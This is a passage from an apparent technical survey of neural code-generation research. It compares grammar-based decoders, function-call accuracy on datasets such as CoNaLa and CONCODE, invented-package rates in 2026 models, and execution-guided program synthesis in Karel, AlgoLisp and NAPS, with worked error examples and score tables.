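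Python's parser rejects a loop header with no body, so a system that builds syntax trees has to add one, presumably a placeholder such as `pass`, which does nothing. Yin and Neubig don't describe this step. Either way, the network never had to predict what went inside the loop or where the loop ended.

Yin and Neubig's model could write fairly complex headers. It correctly produced a loop that goes through two lists in parallel. But given a description of a loop over every `p` in `parts` except the first, it wrote `for p in p[1:]:` instead of `for p in parts[1:]:`, which is grammatical but takes its items from the wrong variable. Such copying errors accounted for 30% of the 100 Django failures that Yin and Neubig examined. In another 25%, the generated code did only part of the task.

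One item did contain a complete loop, packed into a single expression. The task was to apply the function `force_text` to every string in a list, join the results and return them:

```python
return ''.join(force_text(s) for s in strings)
```

The network left out the loop:

```python
return ''.join(force_text(s))
```

This is valid Python too, but nothing tells the program what `s` is.

HearthStone is a better test because a card's class can contain loops with branches inside them. According to Yin and Neubig, most of the correct outputs filled in a template learned from the training cards with values copied from the new card. They also examined 50 failed cards, all of which were only partly implemented. These must be nearly all of the failures in a run, since the test set has only 66 cards.

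Their main example is a card called "Brawl", which destroys all minions except one chosen at random. The network copied the name and the cost correctly. In outline, it then wrote this effect:

```
all_minions = opponent's minions + own minions
for minion in all_minions:
    destroy minion
```

The reference does this:

```
all_minions = own minions + opponent's minions
if there is more than one:
    survivor = random choice from all_minions
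    for minion in all_minions:
        if minion is not survivor:
            destroy minion
```

The network correctly generated the loop and the action inside it, and collected both players' minions, but it left out both branches and the random choice. The order of the two lists makes no difference, but the missing branches make the card wrong whenever there is a minion on the board. The generated code destroys all the minions when there are several, instead of sparing one at random, and it also destroys a lone minion, which the reference code leaves alone.

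Yin and Neubig still saw something encouraging here, because the generated block appears nowhere in the training data, so the network had evidently combined parts of several cards. Their "Hellfire" example shows the same contrast between form and content, though they draw it less explicitly. The card should deal 3 damage to every character. The generated class loops over the opponent's minions and damages each of them, but omits the player's own minions and both heroes. For these cards, generating a loop was easier than getting its targets and exceptions right.

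*Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing* (Rabinovich, Stern and Klein, 2017) describes a decoder with a separate small network, or module, for each construct in the grammar. The module for function calls, for example, passes control to modules for the function and its arguments, so the order in which modules run follows the structure of the syntax tree they are building. The generated code matched the reference code for 18.2% of the HearthStone cards, or 22.7% with extra training on which words of the card to attend to when filling in names and values.

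The system nearly always generated correct code for cards with almost no text. It also usually succeeded when nested function calls expressed the card's effect. Such code might pass a trigger ("whenever a player casts a spell") and a response ("gain 1 attack") to a ready-made `Effect` object, leaving any looping and branching to the game's own code. The hardest cards were those whose code spelled out the logic in a series of statements, with its own loops and branches. For one of these, the output was close to the reference but missed an important statement. For the most complex cards, it differed much more.

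This is the most direct evidence on control flow from these years, but it is only a description of examples. Neither Rabinovich and colleagues nor Yin and Neubig report a separate score for cards whose code contains loops or branches, so the totals don't show how many of the correct classes contained either.

### The successors, up to 2020

Later systems kept the tree and changed how the network built it.

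In *TRANX*, Yin and Neubig (2018) moved the grammar out of the network's design and into a separate text file. To switch from Python to the database language SQL, a researcher writes a new grammar file and a short function that converts finished trees into code. In their Python example, this function is 32 lines long. Their system, TranX, also has a third action that closes a list, such as the statements in a loop's body. It reached 73.7% on Django, or 72.7% without parent feeding. Researchers also used it on CoNaLa, where much of the difficulty is choosing library functions.

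*A Grammar-Based Structural CNN Decoder for Code Generation* (2018) replaces the LSTM with a convolutional network, which combines each element with its neighbours instead of carrying a running state from step to step. It reports large gains over earlier recurrent systems, with a score of 27.3% on HearthStone.

Programmers reuse familiar patterns instead of building every line from single grammar rules, and Shin, Allamanis and colleagues (2019), in *Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing with Learned Code Idioms*, tried to give a network the same ability. Their system, Patois, first searches the training programs for common, fairly large tree fragments, which they call idioms. It then adds each idiom to the grammar as an extra rule. If `sorted(…, reverse=True)` is an idiom with a gap for the list, the network can produce it in one action and then fill the gap, which shortens the derivation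 above from 21 actions to about seven.

Idioms often overlap, so replacing each one in the training data would have discarded up to 75% of their occurrences. Shin and colleagues instead let the network choose either the idiom or the ordinary rule during training wherever both fitted. Exact match on the HearthStone test cards rose from 15.2% to 19.7%, or from 10 cards to 13. On the 66 cards used to choose settings, however, the best version with idioms only equalled the version without them, and the other seven did worse. Many of the popular idioms were class and function definitions or calls to the game's own code, so they helped with the template more than with the logic of an unusual card.

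*TreeGen* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) put a transformer into the grammar-based decoder to handle dependencies between distant parts of a program, such as a condition on line 100 that depends on a variable defined on line 10. By default, however, a transformer treats its input as a flat sequence, in which a node of the syntax tree may be far from its parent.

TreeGen has three parts. The first processes the description, and the second processes the unfinished tree. The third starts from the path between the root and the node to expand, draws on the other two parts, and predicts the next rule. In the second part, an extra operation mixes each node's information with that of its parent and grandparent. Sun and colleagues used this operation only in the first half of the decoder's layers, because later layers mix in so much from elsewhere that a node's own information fades. Exact match was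 31.8% with this design and 25.8% with the operation in all ten layers.

TreeGen's 31.8% was the best HearthStone score among these systems. A standard transformer without the tree structure got 10.6%. Part of TreeGen's lead over Yin and Neubig's 2017 system came from the input, since Sun and colleagues treated each attribute of a card as one unit. When they fed the card in as plain text, as Yin and Neubig had done, TreeGen scored 25.8%. Removing information about the characters in each word lowered the score to 15.2%, while replacing the operation on parent nodes with ordinary layers lowered it only to 27.3%.

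| System | Year | New idea | HearthStone | Cards out of 66 | Django |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 2016 | copying from the card | 4.5% | 3 | 62.3% |
| Yin and Neubig | 2017 | grammar rules as actions | 16.2% | about 11 | 71.6% |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | 2017 | one module per construct | 22.7% | 15 | – |
| TranX, by Yin and Neubig | 2018 | grammar in a separate file | – | – | 73.7% |
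| *A Grammar-Based Structural CNN Decoder for Code Generation* | 2018 | convolutional decoder | 27.3% | 18 | – |
| Patois, by Shin and colleagues | 2019 | common fragments as rules | 19.7% | 13 | – |
| TreeGen, by Sun and colleagues | 2019 | transformer in the decoder | 31.8% | 21 | – |

The number of cards matched exactly rose substantially over the three years, from 3 to 21, though several of the individual steps added only three or four. Exact match is strict, but it missed few correct classes. When Sun and colleagues checked TreeGen's output by hand and accepted renamed variables, the score rose only to 33.3%, or one more card.

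Shin and colleagues described generating real programs with complex control flow, in a general-purpose language, as an open challenge. In the doctoral thesis *Abstraction, Generalization, and Embodiment in Neural Program Synthesis*, from the summer of 2020, Shin wrote that current methods could synthesize only programs of limited complexity, and for only a small part of what users might ask.

### Was it worth building in the grammar?

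The benefit of using a grammar is that the output always parses. *The impact of lexical and grammatical processing on generating code* measured this in 2022 by training otherwise similar systems with and without a grammar. All of the output was valid Python with the grammar and the best other settings, compared with 92% without the grammar. For example, when asked to remove the first element of `text`, the system without a grammar produced `text[1:`, which lacks the closing bracket.

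But valid syntax did not make many more programs correct. On the Django test set, the system with the grammar matched 79.77% of the lines and the one without it 79.61%, a difference of about three lines in 1,805. On CoNaLa the gap was wider, 4.5% against 1.4%, though both scores are very low. Yin and Neubig had found something similar in 2017 when they took the translation model's five best candidates for each description and kept the highest-ranked one that parsed. The scores hardly improved, since a program that fails to parse often has other errors too.

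The handling of variable names made a much larger difference than the grammar. In its simplest configuration, the 2022 system matched 26.9% of the Django lines its developers used for tuning. Adding the grammar raised this to 30.1%. Replacing the variable names with standard placeholders such as `var_0`, then restoring the real names, raised it to 70.4% without the grammar.

The better argument for a built-in grammar is that it saves data. A network trained on 533 cards sees few examples of any construct, and the less grammar it has to learn from them, the more it can use them to learn what the cards mean. TreeGen's lead over a standard transformer, 31.8% to 10.6%, fits this view, but TreeGen also had other features that the transformer lacked, so the lead doesn't show how much the grammar contributed.

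In exchange, the network has to make more decisions. `sorted(my_list, reverse=True)` has 8 tokens but takes 21 actions. HearthStone classes average about 84 tokens, and Yin and Neubig's system needed an average of 142 actions to generate one, even after merging rules. Each new language also needs a grammar and a conversion program, although TranX made this fairly easy.

The grammar's guarantee is also limited, because a tree can follow every rule and still make no sense, for example by calling the list method `append` on the number 1. In the 2022 experiments, the conversion program returned no code for such trees. When the system had to handle the original variable names, this happened often enough that the grammar sometimes lowered the scores. The grammar also can't prevent an error like the one in "Brawl", since the version without the branches is a valid tree.

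*Code Generation from Natural Language with Less Prior Knowledge* (Norouzi, Tang and Cao, 2021) instead used a general-purpose transformer with very little design specific to code. Its encoder was BERT, a network pre-trained on ordinary text, and its decoder was also trained to reconstruct code that came without reliable descriptions. Such code was far more plentiful than code with descriptions, which people had to write or check. The system matched 81.03% of the Django lines, more than TranX or the 2022 system with its grammar.

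## Could they choose the right function to call?

A grammar can guarantee that a function call has its brackets and commas in the right places, but it accepts any name as the function. To get a call right, a system has to choose a function that exists and does what is needed, and supply the right arguments in the right order. An argument can be the result of another call, which also has to be right.

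Take the request to choose a random file from the contents of the C drive. In Python this takes one line:

```python
random.choice(os.listdir('C:\\'))
```

The inner call, `os.listdir`, returns a list of the names in the directory, and `random.choice` picks one of them. The words "choose" and "random" hint at `random.choice`, but finding `listdir` requires some knowledge of Python's `os` module.

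Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating External Knowledge through Pre-training for Natural Language to Code Generation*, gave this request to TranX, which builds a syntax tree from grammar rules and was then the leading system on CoNaLa, the dataset of Stack Overflow questions. TranX wrote:

```python
random.savefig(random(compile(open('C:\\'))+100).isoformat())
```

Python's parser accepts this line, and the names in it are all plausible in Python code, but they don't belong together and almost every call is wrong. `savefig` belongs to a library for drawing charts, not to the `random` module. `open` opens files, not directories, and `isoformat` is for dates.

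### Learning from the manual

Xu and colleagues attributed much of the trouble to a lack of data. CoNaLa has only 2,179 hand-annotated training pairs, far too few to show what Python's functions do, and more annotation would have been expensive. They therefore trained TranX on two larger sources, then fine-tuned it on the annotated pairs.

Xu and colleagues kept the 100,000 automatically mined CoNaLa pairs of descriptions and code that had the highest confidence scores. They made about 13,000 more pairs from the Python 3.7.5 documentation.

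The documentation needed some work, because an entry lists all the arguments that a function accepts, and programmers usually leave out the optional ones. The entry `collections.deque([iterable[, maxlen]])`, in which square brackets mark optional arguments, became three examples:

```
collections.deque()
collections.deque(iterable)
collections.deque(iterable, maxlen)
```

Optional positional arguments have to appear in order, so n of them give n + 1 versions of a call. Optional arguments passed by name can appear in any combination, which gives 2ⁿ versions, or 1,024 for ten arguments. Xu and colleagues kept at most the ten versions with the fewest optional arguments. They described each version with the first sentence of the entry and the first sentence that mentioned each argument used in that version.

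The number of entries for a library says little about how often people use it. The library `curses`, which controls text on a terminal screen, has 178 entries, while `json`, which reads and writes a common data format, has 17, although programmers use `json` much more. Xu and colleagues corrected for this by resampling. For each real pair, annotated or mined, they searched for the most similar documentation pair, and they counted how often the search returned each documentation pair y. They then drew training examples with the probability

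P(y) = freq(y)^(1/τ) / Σ_y′ freq(y′)^(1/τ)

where freq(y) is the count and τ controls how strongly the common functions dominate. Suppose the search returns a `json` example 900 times and a `curses` example 9 times. With τ = 1, the `json` example is 100 times as likely to enter the training data. With τ = 2, the value that worked best, it is 10 times as likely, so rarer functions still get a share.

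| Training data | BLEU | BLEU with reranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2,179 annotated pairs | 27.20 | 30.11 |
| plus 100,000 mined pairs | 28.14 | 31.42 |
| plus documentation, without resampling | 27.84 | – |
| plus documentation, with resampling | 30.69 | 32.26 |

A further step, reranking, rescores the system's candidate programs and can move a better one to the top. The documentation slightly lowered the score without resampling, but with resampling the score rose by about 2.5 points over the mined pairs alone. The gain was about the same for test items with rarely used functions as for those with common ones.

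The overall gain with reranking, from 30.1 to 32.3, is hard to interpret because it falls short of Evtikhiev and Sokolov's 5-point threshold for CoNaLa. Xu and colleagues also measured accuracy on the tokens that make up function calls, which rose from 31.5% to 36.8%, while accuracy on variable names rose from 41.2% to 43.0%. This suggests a real but modest improvement in choosing functions. Nearly two thirds of the call tokens still differed from the reference. Some of those may have been acceptable alternatives, but nobody ran the code to check.

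### Right outside, wrong inside

Some of the improvement was in the arguments. When asked to open the file `f.txt` in write mode, the original system produced `open('f.txt', 'f.txt')`, with the file's name where the mode should be. The improved system produced `open('f.txt', 'w')`. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned the order of the arguments from the documentation and the meaning of `'w'` from the mined pairs, because the documentation's example uses the default mode, `'r'`.

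For the random file, the improved system wrote:

```python
random.choice(os.path.expanduser('C:\\'))
```

The outer function is now correct, and both functions exist. But `expanduser` only replaces a `~` at the start of a path with the user's home directory. There is no `~` here, so it returns the text `C:\` unchanged, and `random.choice` picks one of its three characters, such as the colon. This mistake is in one way worse than `random.savefig`, because Python stops with an error when it reaches a function that doesn't exist, but runs this line without one.

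In a third example, the task was to put a text into lower case and remove everything except letters, digits and spaces. The improved system correctly chose `re.sub` for the removal and gave it the right pattern, but left out the call to `lower`. Xu and colleagues conclude that requests needing nested or chained calls, or functions with many arguments, remained especially difficult.

Training on better mined examples nearly matched the results achieved with documentation. In *Programming Language Agnostic Mining of Code and Language Pairs*, Hu, Methukupalli and colleagues (2022) trained TranX on 100,000 better mined pairs of code and natural language, without documentation or reranking. It reached a BLEU score of 30.68, compared with Xu and colleagues' 30.69. The older mined snippets averaged only 1.07 lines, so they often lacked a necessary step. When asked to write "Hello" to a file, a model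 trained on them produced `f.write('Hello')` without opening the file, while the model trained on the new pairs opened it first.

Even with the new pairs, the model got some arguments wrong. One request was to delete rows from a table based on several columns. The reference solution chains three calls. The model chose `drop`, a reasonable function for the job, but gave it `axis=1`, which deletes a column.

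### A system that could not invent functions

A system can avoid inventing functions by choosing from a fixed list. *Neural Sketch Learning for Conditional Program Generation* (Murali, Qi and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach in Bayou, a system that generates Java methods consisting largely of library calls.

Bayou's network doesn't write code directly. It produces a sketch, which contains the calls, loops, branches and error handling but no variable names. A search procedure then fills in the variables and rejects any combination in which a value has the wrong type, such as a number where a function expects a file. Given only the function name `readLine`, Bayou could produce a program with roughly this sketch:

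```
try
    create FileReader from String
    create BufferedReader from FileReader
    while BufferedReader.readLine()
        (nothing)
    BufferedReader.close()
catch file not found, or other read error
```

The program opens a file, loops through its lines, closes it and handles errors. Of these steps, the input mentioned only reading a line. The loop is empty because the input didn't specify what to do with the lines.

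Murali and colleagues tested Bayou on 10,000 methods from Android apps. For 59% of them, one of Bayou's ten best programs had the same syntax tree as the original, apart from variable names. The figure was 13% for a similar network that wrote code directly, without sketches. On average, the closest of Bayou's ten programs also differed from the original by only 3% in its number of loops, branches and error handlers, compared with 31% for the network without sketches.

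These scores are much higher than any on CoNaLa, but Bayou had a much easier task. Its input was a list of functions, types and keywords taken from the program it had to reproduce, with a median of 13 items, rather than a sentence. With a quarter of the list, typically two items, the score fell to 21%. Bayou also did worse on unfamiliar material. With half the list, it reproduced 44% of all test methods, but only 23% of those whose combination of input and sketch was absent from the training data. Bayou shows that a network combined with a type checker could put library calls into a sensible order, given strong hints about which calls to use, but not that the network could work out the calls from a description.

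### Functions from the same project

A fixed list can't contain functions from the programmer's own project, such as `is_even` in the first section. *Mapping Language to Code in Programmatic Context* (Iyer, Konstas and colleagues, 2018) introduced CONCODE, a dataset that tests how well a system can use the rest of a Java class. Each description comes with a list of about 5 variables and 11 methods on average. The list gives each method's name and return type, but not its code.

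Their main example is a class for vectors, or lists of numbers, that already has a method `add`, which adds a number to every element. The task is to write `inc`, with the description "Increment this vector". A system that knows about `add` can write:

```java
void inc() { add(1); }
```

Otherwise it needs a loop over the elements. A good call can therefore replace control flow that the system would have to generate itself.

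Iyer and colleagues' network splits names such as `addUnderscores` into words, so that it can match them with words in the description, and it can copy a name it has never seen into the code. It first weighs the words of the description and then uses the result to weigh the variables and methods of the class. The scores are for the 2,000 test methods:

| System | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
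| Retrieval, with names swapped in from the class | 2.25% | 20.27 |
| Encoder-decoder | 3.2% | 23.51 |
| Yin and Neubig's tree builder | 6.65% | 21.29 |
| Iyer and colleagues | 8.6% | 22.11 |

The best system matched 172 methods. The BLEU ranking is again misleading, since the highest-scoring system matched fewer than half as many. Iyer and colleagues also examined a sample of 100 outputs on separate development data. They rated 62 totally wrong, 16 mostly correct and 2 equivalent to the reference, and 11 matched it exactly.

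Even the 8.6% is weak evidence about calls, because only 16.2% of the methods in CONCODE call another method of their class, and about a fifth are getters or setters, which typically just return or change one variable. Exact match on the development data fell from 7.05% to 1.6% when Iyer and colleagues hid the class's variables, but only to 6.2% when they hid its methods, a loss of 17 exact matches out of 2,000. Most of the benefit of seeing the class evidently came from its variables.

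The network sometimes chose the right function. For "Convert mixed case to underscores", it correctly called `addUnderscores`, a name outside its vocabulary. For a task that involved clearing stored data, it wrote `region.clear()`, but the reference was `region.evictAll()`. The variable `region` belonged to a different class, whose methods were not in the input, so the network had no information that `evictAll` existed. A follow-up, *Learning Programmatic Idioms for Scalable Semantic Parsing* (2019), beat an improved version of this system by adding common code fragments to the grammar, much as Patois did for Python.

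*JuICe* (Agashe, Iyer and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used Python notebooks, which alternate between text and blocks of code called cells. Its test set came from programming assignments and class exercises. In one notebook, the text above the target cell is "Create and train the model", and the code should create a decision tree, a simple kind of prediction model, and train it on data from earlier cells.

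The best system, an LSTM trained on 1.5 million examples, reached 5.71% exact match and a BLEU score of 20.92. Agashe and colleagues estimated from students' solutions that people would reach 23% exact match and a BLEU score of 60. They also set an easier task, in which the system had to predict only which functions the cell calls, without arguments or variables. Precision is the share of predicted functions that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's functions that the system predicted.

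| What the system saw | Training examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text just above the target | 100,000 | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| Three cells above the target | 100,000 | 37.4% | 33.2% |
| Three cells above the target | 1.5 million | 52.6% | 46.5% |
| People (estimate) | – | 84% | 85% |

The best system missed more than half the functions, even though this task ignored their order and left out very common ones such as `range`. Adding data helped more than adding context, and context beyond three cells made the results worse. In the example above, only the notebook's title mentions a decision tree, and it is six cells above the target, so the best system's input did not show which kind of model to create.

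Calls to the notebook's own functions were rare here too. A function defined in an earlier cell is used in 8.2% of the development and test examples, and Agashe and colleagues give no separate score for these examples.

### Helpers and recursion

In all these tests, the functions to call already existed. Programmers also split a task by writing a helper function first:

```python
def is_large_even(n):
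    return n > 1000 and n % 2 == 0

def sum_large_evens(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if is_large_even(n))
```

To use a helper function of its own, a system has to decide what the helper should do, choose its name and inputs, and then call it in a way that fits its definition. CONCODE can't test this because each item is a single method in a class that is otherwise complete. JuICe excludes target cells with more than one function definition, so no target could contain both a helper and another function that calls it. Bayou also produced one method at a time.

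None of these studies reports how often the systems wrote recursive functions correctly, either. Some of the targets may well be recursive, since a recursive function fits in a single method or cell. Low scores on single functions make it unlikely that systems before 2021 could write helper or recursive functions reliably, but these datasets don't measure this directly, and they don't show that no system could write one.

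### Invented functions in 2026

Large language models chose the right function much more often, but they still sometimes called undefined functions, as Codex did in 2021. Smaller models that year also got arguments wrong. The tool in *Natural Language-Guided Programming*, built on OpenAI's GPT-2, correctly wrote the call to load a table of share prices, but when asked for three of its columns it selected five. The same paper points out that libraries keep changing. TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, had 16 major releases in three years, so a call that was correct in the training data may no longer work.

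*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on 200 coding questions, each with two follow-ups, about Python, Scala, R and Elixir. An answer failed if it tried to install or import something that doesn't exist, called a nonexistent function such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, or gave a real function an invented argument, as in `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 25.7% of its answers and GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, failed on 32.2%. Invented function calls were more common than invented packages.

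These rates are probably far above what programmers see in everyday work. The questions deliberately concern obscure topics, such as five Scala libraries for one way of synchronising computers, and an answer fails if it invents even one thing. Another language model judged the answers, which adds some uncertainty. The rates also can't be compared directly with the 36.8% from 2020, which measured agreement with a reference on much simpler requests.

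With web search, GPT-5.2's failure rate fell to 15.8%, but Claude Opus 4.5's rose slightly, to 29.0%.

Invented packages are easier to count, because public indexes list every real one. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 answers from five models in April 2026 and checked the packages they named against the live indexes for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist at the time. Among 2024 models, the averages had been 5.2% for commercial ones and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the new test did no worse than the commercial ones, but the best result was almost the same as the best from 2024.

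All five models invented 104 of the same package names. This is a security risk because an attacker can register such a name and wait for people to install the package. Within six months, about 1% of the invented names belonged to real packages, at least one of which contained malware.

Churilov did not test agents that can search a package index before they answer. Access to the right information does seem to change which mistakes remain. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), models wrote tests for code in existing projects. For the language Go, giving them more of the project cut invented libraries from 23.2% to 3.9% of the failures that involved invented code, while nonexistent functions in real libraries rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show that such functions became more frequent.

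## Where had loops and branches been generated and checked by running the code?

Between 2018 and 2020, several systems wrote programs with loops and branches that gave the right results when researchers ran them. But the programs were in small languages, or the systems needed instructions that spelled out the steps. One system worked from input that contained no words.

### Karel: loops inferred from grids

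Karel is a language for teaching programming, in which a program moves a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn, and pick up or put down markers. It can also check a few conditions, such as whether the way ahead is clear. This program makes the robot walk to the next wall and take one marker from every cell it enters that has any:

```
def run():
    while(frontIsClear):
        move()
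        if(markersPresent):
            pickMarker()
```

Karel also has `repeat`, which runs a block a fixed number of times. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a network to write programs in a version of Karel without variables or function definitions. The specification was five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran, so the network had to infer where a loop or branch was needed. A sixth pair, withheld from the network, helped to check the result.

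The network learned from about a million randomly generated programs. One part of it converts each pair of grids into a list of 512 numbers. An LSTM decoder then writes the program token by token, combining information from all five pairs.

Ordinary training penalizes the network for writing a program that differs from the reference, even when both give the same result. Bunel and colleagues call this program aliasing. Suppose the robot should leave four markers in a square. The reference program might `repeat` "put a marker, move, turn left" four times. A `while` loop that does the same three things as long as there is no marker in the robot's cell gives the same result, because the fourth pass brings the robot back to its first marker.

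Bunel and colleagues therefore continued the training with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of model answers. The aim was to maximize the expected reward

Σ_λ P(λ | examples) · R(λ)

where λ is a program and R(λ) is 1 if the program is right on all six pairs and 0 otherwise. Since there are far too many programs to add up, they used only the most probable ones, which they found by beam search. The best version also rewarded variety among these candidates and penalized programs that took long to run. It raised the share of correct programs from 71.91% to 77.12%, while exact match fell from 39.94% to 32.17%. Anyone who compared only the text would have concluded that the system had got worse.

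The amount of data mattered much more than the method. With 10,000 training programs instead of a million, the supervised network got 12.58% right, and reinforcement learning raised this only to about 25%. Like the built-in grammars for Python, a handwritten syntax checker made almost no difference on the full dataset, where accuracy with it was 72.07%.

### Running a program before it is finished

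Bunel and colleagues' network generated a whole program before any of it ran. Chen, Liu and Song (2019), in *Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis*, ran each statement as soon as their network produced it. The network then chose the next statement by comparing the current grids, rather than the original ones, with the target grids.

Branches and loops make this harder because not every statement runs on every example. Take the marker program above:

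1. The network predicts `while(frontIsClear)`. The system checks the condition on the five starting grids and sets aside any in which the robot already faces a wall.
2. The network predicts `move()`, and the system moves the robot in the remaining grids.
3. The network predicts `if(markersPresent)`. For the inside of the branch, the system keeps only the grids in which the robot now stands on a marker.
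4. In those grids, the robot's cell has one marker more than in the target, so `pickMarker()` is an easy choice.

The system can treat a loop much like a branch because `while C: B` means the same as "if C holds, do B and then start the loop again". Once the network has written the condition and the body, the loop is complete.

Chen, Liu and Song also trained 15 networks from different random starting points. They discarded every program that failed any of the five visible examples and took the most common of the rest.

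| System | Correct on all six pairs | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Bunel and colleagues, supervised | 71.91% | 39.94% |
| the same, with reinforcement learning | 77.12% | 32.17% |
| Chen, Liu and Song, supervised | 85.08% | 40.88% |
| the same, with reinforcement learning | 86.04% | 39.40% |
| 15 of these networks, majority vote | 92.00% | 45.64% |

Running partial programs gave the largest single gain and made reinforcement learning nearly unnecessary, but it needs example inputs and a language in which an unfinished program can run. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) describes Karel as the ideal case for this reason, and replaces the real interpreter with a learned one to work on a restricted form of C. *Synthesize, Execute and Debug* (2020), by Gupta, Christensen and colleagues, instead added a stage that repairs a program after running it.

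### What the Karel scores depended on

The test programs came from the same random generator as the training programs. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019), Shin, Kant and colleagues rebuilt Bunel and colleagues' supervised network. Their version scored 73.52% before they changed the tests.

The first test used the same programs with more varied grids, and accuracy fell to 27.9%. On grids where 85% of the cells held markers, mostly in large numbers, accuracy was 0.04%. The required loops and branches had not changed, so the network had evidently learned to rely on what typical grids looked like. Training on varied grids largely solved this problem, with scores of 57% to 80% on the narrower test sets.

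When every test program had one `while` loop inside another, the network got 0.64% right, and with a `while` inside an `if` it got 2.23%. Such programs were rare in the training data, so the network may still have been capable of learning them. But its earlier score above 70% was a poor measure of how well it handled nested control flow, even in a language this small. The network also failed on most programs that consisted of a single action, because every training program had at least two actions.

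Shin, Kant and colleagues also collected 36 exercises that teachers had written for students. The original network solved 4, and the one trained on varied grids solved 7. Many of the exercises needed longer programs than the random ones, and all came with fewer than five examples, often just one. When the researchers varied the number of examples during training, the two networks solved 12 and 11 respectively.

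*Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) reports a similar gap. Bunel and colleagues' model scored 21.51% on a test set where models with better-chosen training data reached about 58%. Neither study tested the execution-guided system. It may have done better on unusual grids, but its 92% score was measured on the same kind of random programs.

### AlgoLisp: descriptions of list operations

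AlgoLisp is both a small language for processing lists and a dataset of 99,506 descriptions with matching programs. The descriptions average 38 words and the programs 24 tokens. Polosukhin and Skidanov (2018), in *Neural Program Search*, based the language on Lisp, in which a program is a set of nested function calls. The running example, the sum of the even numbers above 1,000 in a list `a`, could look like this:

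```
(reduce
  (filter (filter a (partial0 1000 <))
          (lambda1 (== (% arg1 2) 0)))
  0 +)
```

The inner `filter` keeps the numbers above 1,000, the outer one keeps those that are even, and `reduce` adds up what is left, starting from 0. `lambda1` defines an unnamed function, here the test for even numbers. The language has no loop statement, so repetition happens inside functions such as `filter`, `reduce` and `map`.

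Chen, Liu and Song describe Lisp-style languages of this kind as limited to sequential programs, without loops or conditionals. For AlgoLisp that is too strict. Bednarek, Piaskowski and Krawiec (2019), in *Ain't Nobody Got Time for Coding*, print a program that their network wrote for a harder task: to find how many numbers from the start of a list `b` appear, in the same order, among the numbers from 0 to `a`. Translated into Python, with names added, it is:

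```python
length = 0
for n in range(0, a + 1):
    expected = b[length] if length < len(b) else 0
    if n == expected:
        length = length + 1
```

This loop has two branches, one of which depends on the result of the other. When Bednarek and colleagues changed the description to start at 1 and stop before `a`, the network changed the range correctly and left the rest unchanged.

The descriptions were much less varied than one would expect from their number. Polosukhin and Skidanov started with several dozen homework tasks from basic computer science courses. They made variants by swapping a word such as "even" for "prime" or "positive" and changing the code to match, then combined tasks at random. The descriptions contain only 281 different words and symbols, and the programs only 72. No test program appears in the training set, but the components of the test programs generally do.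 Polosukhin and Skidanov doubted that models trained on this data would generalize to new types of algorithm.

The system builds a program tree one node at a time. At each empty node, a network gives every symbol a probability, and the search ignores symbols of the wrong type. The search keeps the most probable unfinished trees and runs each finished program on three tests. It stops when a program passes them or when 100 programs have failed. Seven other tests then determine whether the answer counts as correct.

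The description contributed most of the information. Search using the three tests but no network solved 0.6% of the tasks, and a network given examples but no description solved 12.8% with search. The network given the description solved 61.0% alone and 85.8% with search.

Bednarek and colleagues got almost the same result, 83.80%, without search or tests. They also found that for about 10% of the test tasks, the reference program fails at least one of its own tests, so a network that reproduced every reference program would score only about 90%. Their system solved 92.98% of the tasks without this fault.

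SketchAdapt, the system in *Learning to Infer Program Sketches* (Nye, Hewitt and colleagues, 2019), raised the scores to 90.0% on all tasks and 95.8% on the sound ones. Its network can leave holes in a program. It writes the whole program for a familiar request, but might write only `filter(a, <HOLE>)` for an unfamiliar one. A fast search then tries thousands of short expressions in the hole until the program passes the tests. On the full dataset, a plain network did almost as well, solving 88.6% of all tasks and 95.6% of the sound ones.

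The difference was larger for unfamiliar concepts. Nye and colleagues trained both systems on 8,000 programs, none of which contained the test for odd numbers, then tried them on 635 tasks that needed it. SketchAdapt solved 29.8% of these tasks, and the plain network solved 1.1%. The code for "odd" differs from the code for "even" in a single digit. The plain network solved only 4.5% of the "even" tasks because it had so little training data, but its high score on the full dataset clearly depended on having seen the parts of the programs before.

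### NAPS: programs that people had written

In *NAPS*, Zavershynskyi, Skidanov and Polosukhin (2018) converted the contest solutions in their dataset from Java into UAST. This language has `while` and `foreach` loops, branches, variables, and functions that call one another, so it is much closer to Python than Karel or AlgoLisp is. The test set has 485 programs, and people from the contest community were asked to describe each one as a series of instructions, at as high a level as they could.

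The scores were far lower than on AlgoLisp:

| Model | Passes all held-out tests |
|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 0% |
| Encoder-decoder that can copy from the description | 4.7% |
| Tree builder that can copy | 8.8% |

The best model solved only about 43 of the 485 tasks, even though it could use some of the tests to choose among 64 candidate programs for each description. The chosen program was then checked against the remaining tests. Training data was probably a large part of the problem, because only 2,231 training programs had descriptions written by people rather than generated by rules. Zavershynskyi and colleagues found that their model performed poorly on the more varied wording of real descriptions.

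The successes did include real control flow. One description says to set a counter to 1 and, while it is less than the input, subtract it from the input and increase it by 1. The network wrote:

```
var2 = 1
for(; var2 < var0; )
    var0 = var0 - var2
    var2 = var2 + 1
return var0
```

The human solution has an endless loop with a `break` inside, so exact match would have marked this correct program as a failure.

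In another correct program, the main function calls a helper that loops through two lists, with a branch inside the loop. The description gives the loop and the branch but doesn't mention a second function. This is direct evidence that by 2018 a neural system could write a helper function and call it correctly. The helper wasn't carefully designed, though. It takes two arguments that it never uses and has the same name as a function in the human solution, so the network had probably learned a habit of contest programmers.

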